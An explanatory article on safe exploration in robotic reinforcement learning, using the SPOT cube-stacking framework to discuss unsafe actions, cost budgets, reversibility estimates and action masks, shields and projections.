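# Safe exploration in multi-step robotic reinforcement learning

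## How a robot learns a task of many steps by trial and error

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while limiting the harm its trials can do. Here the machine learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent or the learner, tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts toward the actions that bring the highest totals. Nobody shows it the right answers, so it has to try actions whose results it does not know. A bad try in a video game only wastes time, but on a robot it can break a gripper, and in a task of many steps it can also undo the useful work done before it.

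Building a tower of four cubes shows the difficulty on a small scale. The cubes lie scattered on a table under a camera, within reach of an arm with a two-finger gripper. One cube can serve as the base, and the other three each need one grasp and one placement, so the task takes six actions if nothing goes wrong. *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019) sets this task both in simulation and on a real arm. An untrained learner lacks the knowledge that makes the task easy for people. It has yet to discover, for example, that closing the gripper on empty air never picks anything up, or that a cube taken off the top of the tower will have to go back.

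### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward, a number that scores each step. For the tower, the state is the arrangement of cubes and gripper at one moment, and an action is something like "grasp here, with the fingers at this angle". The rule uses probabilities because the same placement sometimes holds and sometimes slides off. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot can observe the state only through its sensors, and Hundt and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the camera image is the state. The fit is good but imperfect because an image from above doesn't show, for example, what lies beneath the top cube.

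A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The learner wants a policy that earns a large total over the whole task, and the usual total counts later rewards for less. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A run of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ is then worth

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

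A robot with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards. If it earns 1 for finishing the tower and nothing before that, then at the first grasp, five steps from the finish, that reward is worth $\gamma^5$. This is about 0.59 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 0.03 if $\gamma$ is 0.5.

The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. With accurate Q-values the choice of policy becomes trivial: in each state, take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way of getting there from arbitrary starting values. After each action the learner computes a target,

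$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a),$$

and moves its old estimate $Q(s_t,a_t)$ some way toward it. Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the robot took there, $r_t$ is the reward that came back, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed. The term with $\max$ is the highest Q-value among all the actions open to the robot in that new state, and $\gamma$ discounts it by one step. So the target is the reward just received plus the learner's present estimate of the best it can still get. If a placement earns 1, the best next action has a Q-value of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the target is 1.4. A learner that had put the placement at 1.0 was 0.4 too low and corrects upward.

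Half of that target is the learner's own guess, which makes long tasks hard to learn even when the robot doesn't have to explore. Suppose the robot earns a reward only for the finished tower, and all its Q-values start at zero. The first time it succeeds and updates the Q-values of its six actions in the order it took them, only the last placement gets a target above zero. The grasp before it gets one on a later pass, and the first grasp gets one last. Errors spread backward in the same way. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action leads one state forward, and the wrong one leads back to the start. The training data was stored in advance and covered the whole lock evenly, so exploration played no part. As the lock grew from 256 states to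 4,096, the performance of ordinary one-step Q-learning fell faster than that of a version whose targets spanned 64 steps.

### Random tries and stored experience

A robot has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never correct Q-values that were too low. The most common remedy is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the robot picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. Designers often start $\varepsilon$ high and lower it as the Q-values improve. The rule does not distinguish actions that only waste time from actions that cause a disaster. When the robot picks at random, a grasp that would topple the tower is as likely as one that would help to extend it.

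Trials on a real robot are hard to collect, so learners store and reuse them. Experience replay, a technique that goes back to Long-Ji Lin in 1992, keeps recent transitions in a memory of fixed size. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The learner repeatedly draws stored transitions and computes new targets for them. When the memory is full, the newest transition replaces the oldest. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, credit the technique with letting the learner use each piece of experience many times and with making training more stable. Old transitions stay usable because the Q-learning target depends only on the reward, the next state and the learner's current estimate of that state's value, not on whether the robot chose the action deliberately or at random. In the simplest form,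 every stored transition has the same chance of being drawn. Prioritized replay favors transitions whose Q-values are far from their targets, because the learner has the most left to learn from them.

The last component is a neural network. A table with one entry per state and action would work for a combination lock, but a camera almost never records the same picture twice. A network can take the picture as input and output Q-values even for scenes that were not in its training data. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) dates the breakthrough to 2013, when a simple network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

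### Visual Pushing for Grasping

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018), a group from Princeton, Google and MIT, combined these pieces in a robot that clears a table. In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they called their system Visual Pushing for Grasping (VPG), because a push can separate tightly packed blocks and make room for the fingers.

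A fixed camera records color and depth, and software turns the recording into a height map, a top-down picture of the table in which each pixel stores both color and height. The map covers a square 44.8 centimeters on a side with 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel covers 2 by 2 millimeters. At any pixel, the robot can either push, by moving the closed gripper 10 centimeters in a straight line, or grasp, by lowering the open fingers over the point and closing them. A conventional motion planner finds a collision-free path for the arm, so the learner only has to choose the action, the pixel, and one of 16 angles.

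VPG uses one network to score pushes and another to score grasps. To handle the angles, it rotates the height map into 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and the networks score only pushes to the right and grasps at one fixed orientation. Each network returns a Q-value for every pixel of every rotated map, which makes $224 \times 224 \times 16 \times 2 = 1{,}605{,}632$ possible actions. The robot scores them all within two and a half seconds and, when it is not exploring, performs the one with the highest Q-value.

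After acting, the robot learns the outcome of only that one action out of 1.6 million. The training step corrects the Q-value at the pixel where the robot acted and passes no error through the others. Learning is still fast because the convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the picture, so what the robot learns about grasping a block in one corner carries over to similar blocks elsewhere without separate trials at every pixel.

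The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0.5 for a push that changed the height map by more than a set threshold, whether or not the change was useful. The discount factor was 0.5, $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over training, and replay was prioritized. On the real robot, Zeng and colleagues dropped 30 toy blocks in front of the arm, let it work until the table was empty, and dropped another 30. The robot learned an effective policy in fewer than 2,000 actions, or about 5.5 hours at ten seconds per action. For comparison, they cite an earlier block-stacking system that needed 10 million transitions, collected in ten hours on 16 robots.

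In simulated tests with blocks deliberately packed to defeat a gripper, VPG completed 82.7% of runs, while a version that could only grasp completed 40.6%. Cutting the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.2, which makes the learner give little weight to future rewards, lowered completion only to 79.1%. Clearing a table takes many steps but apparently needs little foresight, because each successful grasp is rewarded immediately and removed blocks stay off the table.

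Stacking needs one more kind of action. SPOT, the framework that Hundt and colleagues built on VPG, keeps the height map and the 16 angles and adds placing to pushing and grasping. This raises the number of possible actions at each step to $224 \times 224 \times 16 \times 3 = 2{,}408{,}448$.

### Why more steps make exploration harder

A task of many steps succeeds only if every step does. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of completing the whole task as roughly $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N$, where $p_i$ is the probability of completing part $i$. For the six actions of the tower, a robot that gets each one right nine times in ten finishes in 53% of its attempts. One that gets each right half the time finishes once in 64 attempts, and if it is rewarded only for the finished tower, it learns nothing from the other 63. A beginner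 that acts at random succeeds much less often. If every failure sends the robot back to the beginning, it also gets little practice at the last steps, because few attempts reach them.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, faced this problem when training a simulated robot to stack up to six blocks. They observed that finding any reward becomes exponentially harder as the task lengthens, and they called random exploration "not a tenable solution". They instead gave the learner 100 demonstrations recorded by a person in virtual reality. Their robot took 50 small commands a second, so a few seconds of work required hundreds of decisions. VPG and SPOT need far fewer decisions because they treat "grasp here" as a single action. The tower then takes six decisions, but each is a choice among more than two million options,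 many of which close the gripper on nothing.

A failed step can also undo earlier work. Hundt and colleagues call this a progress reversal and point out that it takes more actions to repair as the task goes on. If a robot fails to put the second cube on the first, it is about where it started and can try again at once. If it knocks over a stack of $n$ cubes, it loses all its progress, and repairing the damage takes a number of actions that grows at least in proportion to $n$. In their notation, the number of actions needed to recover is $\Omega(1)$ in the first case and $\Omega(n)$ in the second, where $\Omega$ denotes a lower bound on growth. Even a successful action can cause a reversal, as when the gripper grasps a cube but knocks down the stack beside it.

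Suppose the tower needs three successful placements, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, which is low for a beginner. If a failed attempt leaves the stack standing, the robot needs $3/p$ attempts on average. If every failure brings the stack down to its base, the robot needs three successes in a row, and the average rises to $(p^{-3} - 1)/(1 - p)$.

| Chance that a placement succeeds | Average placements if failures do no damage | Average placements if every failure topples the stack |
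|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 155 |

Toppling adds little time for a skilled robot, but it makes the task ten times longer for one that succeeds one time in five, and every robot that learns from scratch starts out unskilled. The real case is somewhere between the two columns, since some misplaced cubes just land on the table.

The learner also has to work out from the rewards which action caused a failure, a problem called credit assignment. When a tower falls at the fourth cube, for example, the cause may be that the second cube was placed slightly off center several actions earlier. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) names inefficient exploration and poor credit assignment as the reasons long tasks with rare rewards remain difficult.

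The starting point for learning has changed since VPG. According to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose robot arms are now mostly trained by copying large collections of human demonstrations, and trial and error comes afterward, to refine the parts that copying leaves unreliable. In one of the paper's tests, practice raised success at inserting a screw from 20% to 65%. In *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), the robot reached 30 successes out of 30 on every task evaluated, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. This time is not directly comparable with VPG's 5.5 hours, because the EXPO-FT robot began with a policy that others had already trained. Su and colleagues let the robot practice only the few parts of a long task where the trained policy kept failing, and success on the complete task rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from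 50% to 95% on a single arm. A robot that begins with a trained policy makes fewer wild tries, but it still makes some, and its chance of completing the task is still the product of its chances of success at each step.

SPOT belongs to the earlier setting, in which the robot starts with no skill. Andrew Hundt and five colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, with Chris Paxton of the chip company NVIDIA, posted a first version in 2019 and published the finished paper in 2020. The framework, whose name stands for Schedule for Positive Task, combines three ideas. An action mask stops the robot from trying actions that are certain to fail. A zero-reward update then trains the learner as if it had tried such an action and earned nothing. An action that reverses progress also earns zero, neither a reward nor a punishment, and during training the scene then resets. The inspiration was a humane way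 of training pets. For example, to teach a dog named Spot to leave a treat alone on command, the trainer puts one in view and snatches it away if Spot jumps at it, but doesn't scold her. When Spot hesitates after enough repetitions, the trainer says "Good Spot!", praise that the paper's title adapts for a robot, and gives her a different treat.

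## What makes an exploratory action unsafe

Hundt and colleagues write that SPOT explores within "action safety zones" and learns about unsafe regions without exploring them. But on their robot arm, the typical action outside the zone is a harmless grasp at empty air. "Unsafe" can also describe an arm striking a bystander. Evidence that a method prevents empty grasps doesn't show that it prevents collisions, so a claim about safe exploration depends on what "unsafe" means.

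*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) states the problem in general terms as how to keep exploratory actions from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Its example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper distinguishes this problem from a badly chosen objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path even if it knows exactly what will happen. The robot with the wet mop may have a good objective but does not yet know what the action does.

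Random exploration ignores such dangers. Amodei and colleagues point out that R-max, which treats whatever is unexplored as promising, ignores them too. Designers often handle these dangers with hard-coded exceptions, such as making a helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all. For a search-and-rescue robot, designers could probably never list every possible disaster.

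### Four properties of a bad action

The 2016 definition treats "negative" and "irrecoverable" as separate conditions, but describing unsafe actions in a cube-stacking task requires finer distinctions. An action can be certain to fail, reverse progress, be impossible to undo, or cause harm, and each of these can occur without the other three.

A grasp at empty air is certain to fail, but it leaves every cube where it was and uses only one action. A grasp that topples a stack of three cubes may succeed, but the progress function (here, stack height divided by required height) drops from 0.75 to 0.25. The robot can still rebuild the stack because all the cubes are within reach.

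Suppose a push sends a loose cube over the edge of the table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so if there were only four cubes, the tower can no longer be built. Hundt and colleagues ended their real-robot trials as soon as a task became unrecoverable in this way. But their progress function doesn't change, because the stack still stands, and they count a push as successful if it moves an object. By their reward formula, this push would earn a small positive reward.

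Finally, an action can be unsafe because it causes harm, even if it advances the task and can be undone. Suppose the arm places a cube correctly but bruises someone's hand on the way. Progress rises, the robot can remove the cube and return to its old position, and the bruise heals, but the person was still harmed. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) define an error state as one in which the episode ends with damage or injury to the robot or to anything outside it, regardless of success at the task. They define the risk of a state as the probability of ending up in an error state from there.

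| Incident | Certain to fail | Reverses progress | Cannot be undone | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp at empty air | Yes | No | No | No |
| Successful grasp that topples the stack | No | Yes | No | No |
| Push that sends a loose cube off the table | No | No | Yes | No |
| Successful placement that bruises a person | No | No | No | Yes |

SPOT's action mask on the robot covers only the top row. It removes grasps where the depth image shows nothing to hold, but makes no predictions about falling stacks, rolling cubes or people. Hundt and colleagues once used a mask to prevent a harmful action, keeping a robot out of lava in a simulated grid world.

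### How much harm a standard allows

To limit harm, the designer first defines some events as constraint violations and assigns each a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The robot tracks this cost separately from its reward. The designer must then decide how much cost to accept. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of formulating this limit, and three of them account for most of the disagreement.

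The strictest rule allows no violation at any step, with probability 1. A weaker rule bounds the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation in the episode}) \le p_{\max}.$$

The most popular formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary decision process, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

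$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. Wachi and colleagues explain its popularity by its form. The cost total looks just like the reward total, so existing methods can handle both.

A robot that has one collision per 100 episodes on average, with a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, has an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, well within a budget of 0.05. It also satisfies a probability bound of 5%, but not one of 0.1%, and it breaks the no-violation rule. At that rate, it would have about 100 collisions over 10,000 training episodes. To have a 95% chance of completing all 10,000 without a collision, it would need a collision probability of roughly 1 in 200,000 per episode.

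An undiscounted budget of 0.05, at a cost of 1 per violation, also keeps the probability of at least one violation at or below 5%, because the expected number of violations is never smaller than that probability. However, keeping the probability below 5% does not guarantee that the robot stays within the budget. A robot that hits a shelf in only one episode out of 100, but hits it ten times in that episode, has a violation probability of 0.01 and an expected cost of 0.1, which is twice the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that the two formulations "are not equivalent", and that robotics often needs the bound on probability.

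Discounting can make a budget nearly meaningless. If the discount factor $\gamma_c$ is 0.9, a collision at step 30 counts as only 0.04 of a collision, so a policy that collides at step 30 of every episode meets the budget of 0.05.

Individual episodes can also do far more or less damage than the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small decision process in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right does neither. It compares the best policy under a fixed damage limit with the best policy under a limit on expected damage. When both limits are five units, the first policy does exactly five units of damage in every episode. The second goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so about one episode in six has no damage and about one in six has ten units or more.

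Wachi and colleagues note that stricter standards usually reduce reward. In practice, engineers mix standards. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) gives the example of combining hard limits on what the actuators may do with soft limits on the states the robot may enter, which the system encourages but does not enforce. In their 2016 definition, Amodei and colleagues weigh harm against the value of exploring, whereas all these standards, whether budgets or bans, fix the limit beforehand, however much the robot might learn by exceeding it.

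### A safe policy can have an unsafe training history

A safety standard can apply to the finished policy or to every policy the robot uses during training. A robot whose finished policy never touches anyone may have learned it through a hundred collisions. García and Fernández explain that this is a natural outcome of random exploration because a learner without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

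Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by this criterion. Among those that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, they credit only one, called DOPE, with a guarantee that holds during training. Guarantees during training are the norm among algorithms for the no-violation rule. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carry the budget over to training by requiring

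$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy the robot uses in episode $n$ and $J_c$ is its expected total cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, impose the same requirement on their system SOOPER. This is a real improvement on safety at the end only, but it is still a statement about averages. With a budget of 0.05 and a cost of 1 per collision, a robot could have 500 collisions in 10,000 episodes and comply throughout.

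No algorithm can meet such a requirement without prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues call safety "generally ill-posed" in that case, because there is no way to certify any policy as safe, including the one the robot starts with. Their guarantee depends on two assumptions: that a rough model of the robot's dynamics is available, with a known limit on its error, and that at least one policy stays within budget under all dynamics the model allows.

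The method of Mestres and colleagues also covers the training period. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a small margin of the constraint, and the margin shrinks as the learner collects more trial runs before each update. The guarantee becomes less likely to hold as the number of updates grows. In their humanoid and drone tests, the policies went from simulation to the hardware without further training, so the drone's collision-free flights are evidence only about a finished policy. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that some assumptions behind the theorems do not hold in the version they ran.

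### Keeping the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety by whether the agent can recover rather than by cost. Many theoretical guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a skier goes down into a valley with no lift.

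Their remedy is to restrict the robot to policies that keep a way home. Suppose the robot starts at $s_0$, explores with policy $\pi_o$, and receives a recall order at some time $T$. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr(\text{the robot gets back to } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r) \ge \delta.$$

The probability of returning accounts for both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about the world. The same return policy must work in all the worlds the robot considers possible. If the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and the robot can't tell which world it is in, the existence of a path in each world isn't enough.

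The definition applies to policies, and Moldovan and Abbeel argue that it must. In one of their counterexamples, two policies begin with the same action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other always leads to a trap. Whether the first action is safe therefore depends on what the robot does next. This limits the guarantees of any rule that judges actions one at a time, such as an action mask.

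Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore constrain a lower bound on the return probability, which is easier to compute but rules out some safe policies. They tested this on a simulated rover that explored a 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get permanently trapped in a crater. They measured learning by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's terrain map fell.

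| Required probability of return | Reduction in map uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Loosening the safety requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 helped a great deal, but dropping it altogether was worse than any of the cautious settings. Safety and efficiency went together here because the accident also ended the exploration. This reason does not apply to collisions that leave the robot in working order.

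At the stacking table, the return condition rules out knocking a cube over the edge, since no policy can bring it back, but still permits the bruised hand, since the arm can return to its starting position. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) closes part of this gap with an algorithm called SafeMDP, which adds a separate safety constraint. SafeMDP preserves the ability to return and visits only states and actions already established, from nearby measurements, to satisfy that constraint.

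### Estimating from experience what can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a probabilistic model of the world. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility without one. They define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$ as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to $s$ afterward:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr_{\pi}(\text{return to } s \mid a \text{ taken in } s).$$

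*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) scores an action's reversibility from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible. This score is generally hard to compute directly, so the method trains a neural network on the simpler task of predicting which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If a robot can knock a cube off a table but cannot put it back, the cube on the floor always comes after the cube on the table, and the network becomes confident about the order. The network cannot learn such an order from a gripper that repeatedly opens and closes, because either position can come first.

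The predictions yield an empirical reversibility $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$, the estimated probability that $s$ comes later than the state that followed $a$. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\varphi_\pi$ is the chance of return under the policy $\pi$ that generated the data. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that this policy gets back at most 10% of the time. A better policy might do so easily. A beginner that can topple a stack but has never built one produces data in which toppling looks permanent.

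The paper's second result for this problem is that if the policy tries every action with probability at least $\rho$, the estimate for an action that the robot can reverse in $K$ steps is at least $\rho^K/2$. This bound is too small to help much with SPOT's 2.4 million actions. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\rho$ is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, and the guaranteed minimum for an action that takes one grasp and one placement to reverse is about $10^{-15}$. Many neighboring pixels would work equally well, so the real estimate should be higher, but the theorem alone is not enough to distinguish a toppled cube from a lost one.

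Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate either to penalize transitions that are hard to reverse or to reject such actions and draw again from the policy. They tested the rejection filter in Turf, a small simulated world where walking on grass permanently spoils it. The agent learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. But the filter had been trained beforehand on runs of a random policy, which was free to walk on the grass. The penalty helped in the puzzle game Sokoban, where a box pushed against a wall is often stuck for good, and the agent trained with it solved all 1,000 test levels.

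The threshold for rejecting an action must be high enough to stop irreversible actions, but if it is too high, the agent may not learn its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes using a single threshold for all situations. It also criticizes drawing training pairs from a fixed time window, because this misses long routes back to an earlier state. For example, one Sokoban push in the 2021 paper takes at least 17 moves to reverse.

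Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would not measure harm. Some irreversible actions are good. Grinsztajn and colleagues observe that an irreversible step can permanently remove a risk, and Sokoban sometimes requires a push that can't be undone. A harmful action can also appear reversible. An overhead picture of the table may look the same before and after the arm strikes someone standing beside it, so a network trained on such pictures could rate the blow as reversible. To count the collision as harm, the robot needs a separate penalty signal.

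## Limiting exploration with an action mask

Some failures are predictable from the camera image alone, without any estimate of risk or reversibility. If the height map shows bare table around a point, a gripper that closes there will catch nothing. Hundt and colleagues build this knowledge into an action mask, a function $M(s,a)$ that takes the current state $s$ and a possible action $a$ and returns 0 if the action is certain to fail and 1 otherwise. If $A$ is the set of all actions, the mask leaves the permitted set

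$$M_t(A) = \{a \in A \mid M(s_t,a) = 1\}$$

in state $s_t$. The mask is different from the success signal that determines the reward. The gripper's sensor can confirm a miss only after the fingers have closed, whereas the mask needs only the picture taken beforehand, the same one from which the networks compute Q-values.

### One decision

The robot computes Q-values for all 2.4 million actions, and the software then removes every action for which the mask returns 0. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule then chooses among the rest. Suppose there were only four actions, and training had just begun:

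| Action | Q-value | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp at bare table | 0.9 | 0 |
| Grasp a loose cube | 0.7 | 1 |
| Grasp the top cube of the stack | 0.6 | 1 |
| Push a loose cube | 0.2 | 1 |

The mask stops the robot from grasping at the bare table, which it would otherwise do because the network has not yet learned to avoid it. The robot instead grasps the loose cube or, if it is exploring, picks each of the three permitted actions with probability 1/3.

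SPOT's mask permits a grasp only if there is depth data near the chosen point. As a rough illustration, suppose four cubes each cover 20 by 20 pixels and the mask leaves a five-pixel margin on every side. The mask then permits 3,600 of the 50,176 pixels, or 7%, so a random grasp is about 14 times as likely to land on or beside a cube with the mask as without it.

The mask permits actions that Hundt and colleagues call "worth exploring", but a permitted action may still be a bad choice. In the table above, the mask permits grasping the top cube of the stack, which would undo a placement. It also permits grasping at an angle where the fingers come down on the cube instead of around it. The robot has to learn from experience to avoid both.

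In simulated tests of stacking and row-making, adding only the mask raised the average share of completed trials from 88% to 95%. Action efficiency, the smallest number of actions the task needs divided by the number the robot used, rose from 23% to 37%. These averages come from two runs per task and setting. The mask could not make up for an unsuitable reward. When the learner received a discounted reward only from the end of each trial, the mask raised the success rate of grasps from 5% to 32%, but the robot still never stacked four cubes in 20,000 training actions.

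Hints that point the robot toward particular places have worked less well than masking. When the VPG team tried rules that named exact locations to explore, performance fell. Hundt and colleagues think their mask works better because it removes only hopeless actions and leaves the rest open.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022), a survey, explains that the learner also has to apply the mask when it computes targets. Otherwise, the robot could value a state for an action it can never take. If the best permitted action in the next state has a Q-value of 0.6 and a masked one has an untested Q-value of 0.9, an unmasked maximum with a discount factor of 0.5 adds 0.45 to the target instead of 0.30.

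### When the mask is wrong

The mask can err, although Hundt and colleagues call it an oracle, which amounts to assuming that it never does. Suppose one of the four cubes is polished steel. Many depth cameras measure distance from infrared light that comes back from the scene, and a mirror-like surface can reflect that light away from the camera. The camera then gets no reading, the mask returns 0 for every grasp at that spot, and the robot never attempts a grasp that would have worked.

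Further training cannot correct this error. If the robot underestimates a permitted grasp, a random try will eventually succeed and raise the grasp's Q-value. But the robot also chooses its random actions from the permitted set, so it would never try to grasp the steel cube. SPOT's zero-reward updates would even reinforce the error by training the network to predict zero reward for that grasp. If the tower needs all four cubes, the robot can never build it.

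In the notes to their code release, *2020 "Good Robot!" Paper Release*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) record a missed detection on the SPOT robot. In a real-world test, the robot completed a row but the sensor didn't register it. The operator slid the blocks to the middle of the workspace, keeping their relative positions, so that the software would score the row. The error affected the row detector, not the mask, but it shows that software can miss blocks that are present.

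*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) notes that most methods for removing actions assume a reliable signal of which ones to remove. It also describes a partial remedy, a wheeled robot by Tsampazis and colleagues whose mask switches between ultrasonic and touch sensors. The robot succeeded in more than 98% of runs and tolerated the loss of half its distance sensors. For the steel cube, the mask could also use the color image, where the cube is visible.

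A mask can also make the opposite error and permit an action it should have removed. This does little harm with SPOT's grasp mask. If a stray reading makes bare table look like an object, the robot closes its gripper on air, gets no reward and lowers the Q-value of that grasp. But if the mask is supposed to prevent collisions, the robot learns of the error only by colliding. When it is unclear whether an action should be masked, a mask meant for efficiency should therefore permit it, while one meant for safety should block it.

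Krasowski and colleagues build this caution into their definition of a safety check, which may reject safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one. If the check rejects too many safe actions, a vehicle may never leave the side of the road. The safety guarantee holds only if the robot observes its state within known noise bounds, so engineers must also verify the perception system.

### Danger several steps ahead

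A mask that checks only one step ahead can permit each action leading up to an accident. Suppose a cart drives toward a wall at 2 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs one meter to stop. The mask checks every tenth of a second whether the cart's next position is free. At 0.9 meters from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable, but the mask still permits every action because the cart moves only 0.2 meters per step. The mask starts rejecting actions when the wall is less than one step away, and by then it has to reject even full braking, so no permitted action remains.

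Krasowski and colleagues avoid this by approving an action only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one approved action. A robot that starts in a state with an approved action will therefore have one at every step until the episode ends. To check this efficiently, the designer can compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states within which some controller can always keep the robot. For the cart, this set contains all speeds $v$ and distances $d$, in meters and seconds, that satisfy $d \ge v^2/4$. The mask then only needs to check that the next state is in the set. Alternatively, the program can predict several steps ahead and require that the plan end in a safe condition, such as a standstill.

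This partly answers Moldovan and Abbeel's objection that the safety of an action depends on what the robot does afterward. The mask still evaluates one action at a time, but the precomputed set guarantees a safe continuation. This guarantee requires a model that covers all relevant motions and disturbances. To prevent a tower from falling at the fourth cube because the second was off center, the designer would need a model of how placement errors add up, which SPOT's grasp mask does not include.

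### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep a learner from performing unsafe actions. Masking restricts the learner to safe actions before it chooses. Replacement lets the learner propose any action but swaps an unsafe one for a safe one, either chosen at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Projection also lets the learner propose any action but changes an unsafe one to the nearest safe action.

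Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, is mostly a form of replacement. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen, and a program translates them into a checker. The learner submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of the listed actions is safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that this works only when there are few states, because the computation needed to build the checker grows exponentially with the number of states.

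When actions form a list, masking means deleting entries. A joint velocity, however, can take any value in a range, so the program needs a way to fit the learner's choices into the permitted part. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose three, of which the ray mask matters most here. It draws a ray from the center $c$ of the permitted set through the proposed action $a$ and shrinks the distance between them:

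$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c).$$

The two $\lambda$ terms are the distances along the ray from $c$ to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full action range. Suppose a joint velocity can range from −1 to 1, but an obstacle makes velocities above 0.2 unsafe. The permitted set then runs from −1 to 0.2, and its center is −0.4.

| Method | Unsafe proposal of 0.6 becomes | Safe proposal of 0.1 becomes |
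|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A random value from −1 to 0.2, or a fail-safe value such as 0 | 0.1 |
| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ray mask | 0.03 | −0.19 |

Projection changes every proposal above 0.2 to 0.2, so the robot does much of its exploration at the limit of the safe range. Random replacement spreads these proposals evenly over the safe range, which helps exploration but discards the values the learner proposed. The ray mask keeps the order of the proposals, but it changes safe ones too.

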